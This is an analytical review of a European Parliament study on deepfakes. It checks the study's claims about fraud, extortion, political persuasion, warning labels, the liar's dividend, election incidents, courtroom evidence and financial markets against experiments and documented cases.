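Bateman examined ten ways in which synthetic media could cause financial harm and described them as "largely unrealized". The study discusses four of them besides payment fraud. For these four, the evidence at the time was as follows:

| Scheme | Already reported | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | In April 2020, local authorities in India said they had received reports of it | Software that collects photographs from social media, makes fake pornography and contacts victims in bulk |
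| Identity theft | Profiles of invented people with AI-generated faces, which contacted investors and officials | Cloning a real customer's face or voice to gain access to a bank account |
| A fake relative in need | Some victims believed that a caller had cloned a relative's voice, but nobody had verified this | Routine use by criminals |
| Stock-price manipulation | No documented case | A fabricated private remark by a chief executive, or a network of AI-run accounts that attack a brand |

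The study is not always careful about this distinction. It says that criminals "are using" deepfakes to pose as family members, where Bateman had found only unverified reports. It more cautiously treats harms involving stock prices and stolen identities as possibilities. That caution was reasonable because the South China Morning Post found little evidence at the time that scammers could easily fool facial recognition.

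Bateman rated the financial threat from deepfakes in 2020 as low, mainly because criminals already had easier methods that worked. Most extortionists who claimed to have embarrassing pictures were bluffing, and their victims often paid anyway. A deepfake phone call needed research and a person to control it, whereas one email could go to thousands of employees. Bateman therefore expected deepfakes to appeal mostly to skilled criminals with carefully chosen targets.

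The best-known later case fits that description. In early 2024 an employee of the British engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 payments. The loss was about a hundred times larger than in the 2019 case. The evidence is also better, because Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

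Bateman cites official figures for American losses reported in 2019, which include more than $1.7 billion from payment fraud against businesses, $667 million from impostor scams and $107 million from online extortion. These totals cover every method, from forged invoices to cloned voices, so a rise in them would not by itself show that deepfakes were responsible.

### Did misuse become more likely?

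Van Huijstee and colleagues predicted in July 2021 that malicious use of deepfakes would probably change within five years from a "high impact, but low likelihood risk" to one of moderate to high likelihood. They did not define likelihood. If it means the chance that someone somewhere misuses a deepfake, it was already 100% in 2021. The prediction is more informative if it means the chance that a particular person or company becomes a target.

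The forecast's starting point of "low" was doubtful for sexual deepfakes. The forecast describes them as a problem mainly for female celebrities, yet the study's next chapter covers the Telegram bot, whose users mostly wanted pictures of private individuals. Some of the predicted change had therefore happened before the forecast.

The direction was still right. By October 2024, undressing bots on Telegram had millions of users and there were documented cases of sextortion, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024). Grok then made this kind of abuse available in a general-purpose chatbot. "Moderate" seems a fair description of the risk for women in the European Parliament, because about 3% had a fake sexual image online when the researchers searched, and many more had a page that invited visitors to make one.

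For fraud, the forecast is plausible but much harder to confirm. The Arup case shows that the impact can be high, and Bateman's argument about cost is weaker now that a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. But we cannot tell from a few prominent cases how likely an ordinary company is to receive such a call. To measure that, investigators would have to note whether each fraudster used a deepfake, which is difficult when, as in 2019, nobody has a recording of the call.

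## Harm to society: experiments and scenarios

Claims about harm to society need evidence other than police reports, because nobody can report a loss of public trust the way a person can report losing money to a cloned voice. Van Huijstee and colleagues list nine such harms, including manipulated elections, damage to the courts and a general erosion of trust. They acknowledge that the harms that had not yet occurred in 2021 were mainly these societal ones. They call them "entirely plausible" and expect them to occur if governments do nothing and the technology spreads.

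Van Huijstee and colleagues are mainly concerned about disinformation, which is false information spread deliberately to cause harm. A deepfake may convince people by itself or add apparent proof to an existing lie. A campaign may also combine a deepfake with micro-targeting, which means sending different groups of voters the messages most likely to influence them. The experts they interviewed were less worried and considered deepfakes a minor part of a much larger problem. Van Huijstee and colleagues support their claims mainly with four experiments.

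### Do political deepfakes persuade people?

For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick used an existing deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". They randomly assigned 2,005 people in Britain to watch either the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking, or a 4- or 26-second clip without the reveal. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump this, only 16% said yes, while 33% did not know. The clips deceived no more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure (about 36%, compared with 27.5%).

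Vaccari and Chadwick also concluded that this uncertainty reduced trust in news on social media. The effect was tiny, about 0.015 points on a four-step scale, and the videos had no direct effect on trust. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the cuts may have created uncertainty or the reveal may have removed it. Van Huijstee and colleagues correctly report the main result as uncertainty more than deception. But one viewing of one video is weak support for their suggestion that a deepfake attack could cause a lasting loss of confidence in politics.

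For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues made a deepfake in which a leading Dutch Christian Democrat seems to joke about Christ's crucifixion. About half of the 278 participants saw the deepfake, and the rest saw the original clip. Those who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.62 in the other group. The two groups' opinions of his party did not differ significantly.

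The researchers recruited many Christians to imitate micro-targeting, and expected the joke to affect them most. Instead, ratings of the politician fell among non-religious participants and hardly differed among Christians. The researchers then looked only at Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the party. In this group, those who saw the fake rated both the politician and the party lower, but this compared 14 people with 10. The difference for the politician would not be statistically significant in a conventional two-sided test.

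Van Huijstee and colleagues rely too heavily on this experiment. They cite it as evidence that a deepfake can reduce trust in a party, although the effect appeared only among those 24 people. They also refer to research on micro-targeting in their option of banning deepfakes in political advertising, and this is the only such experiment they discuss.

Neither experiment compared a deepfake with the same lie in another form. Barari, Lucas and Munger did so in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), which the study cites in its 2021 preprint form. They surveyed 5,724 Americans, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Participants saw a news feed, and some versions contained an invented scandal about the politician Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw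 it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the other versions did, but the difference was not significant.

The study contradicts itself on whether deepfakes are more effective than other forms of disinformation. One chapter cites Barari, Lucas and Munger for the finding that deepfakes deceive people no more often than text or audio. A later footnote cites Dobber and colleagues as evidence that deepfakes may be more powerful than false news stories and Twitter trolls. The study does not discuss the conflict. Barari's team has the better evidence because it compared the formats within one experiment. Dobber and colleagues had no text or audio group and compared their result with other researchers' studies of quite different messages.

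Later experiments give some support to the view that video does more harm than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but the text versions did not. Conventionally edited videos also did this damage, so the cause was probably the video format and not AI. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better one from a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest. In American and Dutch experiments covered in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, politicians' reputations also suffered when viewers realised that the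 videos were fake.

### Warnings, labels and trust

According to the study's summary, an experiment has shown that "the mere existence of deepfakes feeds distrust in any kind of information". The source is an early version of Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow's *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), which tested a narrower claim. In its first experiment, 1,396 people watched an invented politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

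The warning made people more inclined to call the video fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24% to 35%.

The warnings therefore made people more suspicious without making them better judges. This matters because news reports about deepfakes often sound similarly alarming. But all the participants, warned or not, lived in a world with deepfakes, so the experiment could not measure the effect of deepfakes merely existing. It also tested one political video shown immediately after a warning, not "any kind of information", and did not measure how long the suspicion lasted. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways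 of informing people may work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games helped people spot political deepfakes. Van Huijstee and colleagues describe the experiment more accurately in a later chapter than in the summary, which politicians are probably more likely to read.

A label on a particular video might work better than a general warning. The AI Act's labelling duty relies on people discounting a deepfake once they know what it is. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, people watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a face-swapped version. A control group saw the real recording with the confession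 drowned out by a slot machine. Participants then rated the man's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. The specific label thus removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect, but those who read it, even those who believed it, still thought the man guiltier than people who had never heard the confession did. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that the set-up contributed to this result, since the official was fictional and participants may have treated the video as part of his story.

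Labels therefore seem useful but insufficient. More than two dozen American states have laws on political deepfakes during election season, most of which require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

### The liar's dividend

The same experiment shows how a guilty person could benefit from a false label. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the real confession was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when the existence of deepfakes lets them plausibly call a genuine recording fake. Van Huijstee and colleagues adopt the idea without citing a direct test of it.

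Across several studies, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians gained support, and not only from their own party's voters, by falsely claiming that a real scandal was fake (*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). But the claim was less believable when the scandal was on video than when it was reported in writing. This is somewhat reassuring about video, although deepfakes have improved since 2024.

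Voters can also dismiss genuine footage that hurts their side without being prompted. In a second experiment by Barari's team, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a genuine recording in which Obama hinted at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Ternovski and colleagues note that in January 2021 some Trump supporters suggested his video conceding the election was a deepfake. Partisans dismissed unwelcome news long before deepfakes existed, so we can't tell from either example how much the technology has added to the problem.

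### Gabon, Malaysia and the "Volkov" calls

The study describes three political incidents, none of which involved a confirmed deepfake.

In 2018, the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo Ondimba, had not appeared in public for months, and many people believed he was ill or dead. A video of him was then posted online, a rumour spread that it was a deepfake, and soldiers later attempted a coup. Van Huijstee and colleagues write that this rumour "led to" the coup attempt. In the more cautious headline of the Washington Post article they cite, misinformation "helped spark" it. The president's long absence had already caused suspicion, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the rumour. The authors treat the case as evidence that deepfake videos can cause unrest, but it is better evidence that false suspicion of a deepfake can do so.

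In the Malaysian case, from 2019, a widely shared video seemed to show a political aide confessing to a sexual relationship with a male cabinet minister. The authors call the video a deepfake and write that it destabilised the coalition government. But the headline of their source, a Malay Mail article, leaves open whether the confession was "real or a deepfake". If it was real, the case is a political scandal and not an example of harm from deepfakes. Two chapters later, the authors write that deepfakes of politicians had not yet caused much of a stir.

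In 2021, several European parliamentarians held video calls with a man they took for Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Newspapers reported a deepfake, but the pranksters responsible said they had used a lookalike. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" grants that there was probably no deepfake, but still concludes that the technology calls for more distrust of video calls. A better lesson is that parliamentary offices should confirm a caller's identity through a second channel, which would stop a lookalike as well as a deepfake.

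These cases support the concern about trust, because politicians and the public were ready to believe in deepfakes, but they do not show that a fabricated video can bring down a government.

### Deepfakes in elections

In the study's political scenario, a foreign intelligence service fakes a video of European health ministers admitting that they are withholding vaccines. Automated accounts spread it among people who are already angry about the pandemic. According to the study, many viewers would probably keep believing the message, or at least distrust the ministers, even after proof that the video is fake. The study adds that an attacker could do the most harm to an election by releasing a deepfake early enough for it to spread but too late for the target to respond. Its examples of such interference, the 2016 American and 2017 French elections, were both held before the first deepfakes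 appeared on Reddit.

More damaging fakes tend to be less believable, which would be a problem for such an attacker. In the second experiment by Barari's team, 89% of participants recognised a deepfake in which Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about taxes. The attacker in the scenario partly avoids this problem by targeting people who already think the worst of the ministers.

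Reactions to a real deepfake in Sudan suggest that political loyalty matters a great deal. In March 2024, a news presenter shared a recording in which the head of the army, General al-Burhan, seemed to discuss military operations with a deputy. The presenter accused al-Burhan of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the 106 most-liked comments. Most of the distrust came from disagreement with the presenter's political message, not from signs of AI, and some people believed the recording but rejected the presenter's account of it.

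There have been other confirmed attempts. In March 2022, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, but it was too crude to fool many viewers. In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice encouraged them to skip the state's primary. The call reached them directly, so it did not need to spread on social media. However, we can't infer from the number of recipients how many stayed at home.

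Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a deepfake detector on 187,778 posts with images published on X, Bluesky and Reddit around election day. It flagged 5.9% of the images. Because the detector missed about a fifth of fakes and wrongly flagged just under 1% of real images, the true share was probably nearer 6.6%. About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fake news pictures were rarer but attracted more views than most other political fakes.

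These figures make a flood of influential deepfakes in that election unlikely, but they have important gaps. Livernoche and colleagues counted any AI-generated image as a deepfake, including some simple logo edits, and left out video and audio, the main subject of the Parliament's study. View counts on X also do not cover private chats or phone calls. A low average does not rule out the attack in the scenario, which requires only one successful video at the right moment.

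Kapoor and Narayanan analysed 78 political deepfakes, most of them from elections in 2024, and similarly concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. The public is much more worried than these findings justify. In a survey of eight countries cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. The American Prospect's April 2026 report describes American politics as "inundated" with deepfakes. Their number may therefore well have grown since the Canadian count, but that would not show that they change votes.

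### A forged phone call in court

In the study's courtroom scenario, police arrest a popular politician shortly before an election because of a recorded phone call about bribes. Political opponents have fabricated the call with AI, and the politician spends election day in prison. Something similar has happened without AI. In *Batiashvili v Georgia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the presumption of innocence in a case where the authorities had tampered with a recorded phone conversation and given it to a television channel to make a politician look guilty. The study also describes a custody dispute in which a mother edited a recording so that the father seemed to make threats.

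In 2025, a Californian judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The witness's flat voice and repeated facial movements had aroused suspicion. The case confirms that deepfakes can reach a courtroom, but not that they often mislead judges. Because we learn only about the fakes that somebody notices, the known cases probably make courts look better at spotting them than they are.

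Exposing a fake may not completely undo its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a fabricated confession still influenced participants who knew it was fake, and the same might be true of jurors. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfaked witness accused someone of a crime, and giving people extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make a warning more effective. Van Huijstee and colleagues also warn that a genuine witness may see a deepfake outside court and then testify honestly about what it showed.

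Checking recordings also costs money. Courts already require a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, and "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" suggests that some countries may need to add checks for deepfakes. In a civil case, the parties may have to pay forensic experts themselves, which favours the richer side. Detection software makes too many mistakes to settle on its own whether a recording is genuine. The study notes that the proposed AI Act classed police use of such software as high-risk, partly because defendants need to be able to challenge its results.

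The opposite danger is that courts reject genuine evidence. The study cites legal scholars who fear that prosecutors will have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that each recording is authentic. This fear is probably overstated, since in American law that standard applies to the elements of the crime, not to every item of evidence. The problem would matter most when a recording is the only important evidence.

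Police can make this mistake too. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, they falsely accused a woman of trying to get teenage cheerleaders removed from their squad with a fabricated video of them vaping. Ternovski and colleagues recount that forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation and that the arresting officer admitted relying on his "naked eye".

### Financial markets

The study describes a hypothetical case in which fabricated statements about a dispute between Saudi Arabia and Russia over oil production could move the oil price and so affect the world economy. But it also cites Bateman's conclusion that deepfakes pose no serious threat to the global financial system or to national markets in healthy, mature economies. Bateman saw more danger for countries already in crisis and for emerging markets, where weaker institutions may be slower to restore confidence.

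An incident in May 2023 fits this assessment. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped but recovered within minutes after officials denied the report. Traders could quickly check the claim against reliable sources. This may be harder in a country where few people trust official statements.
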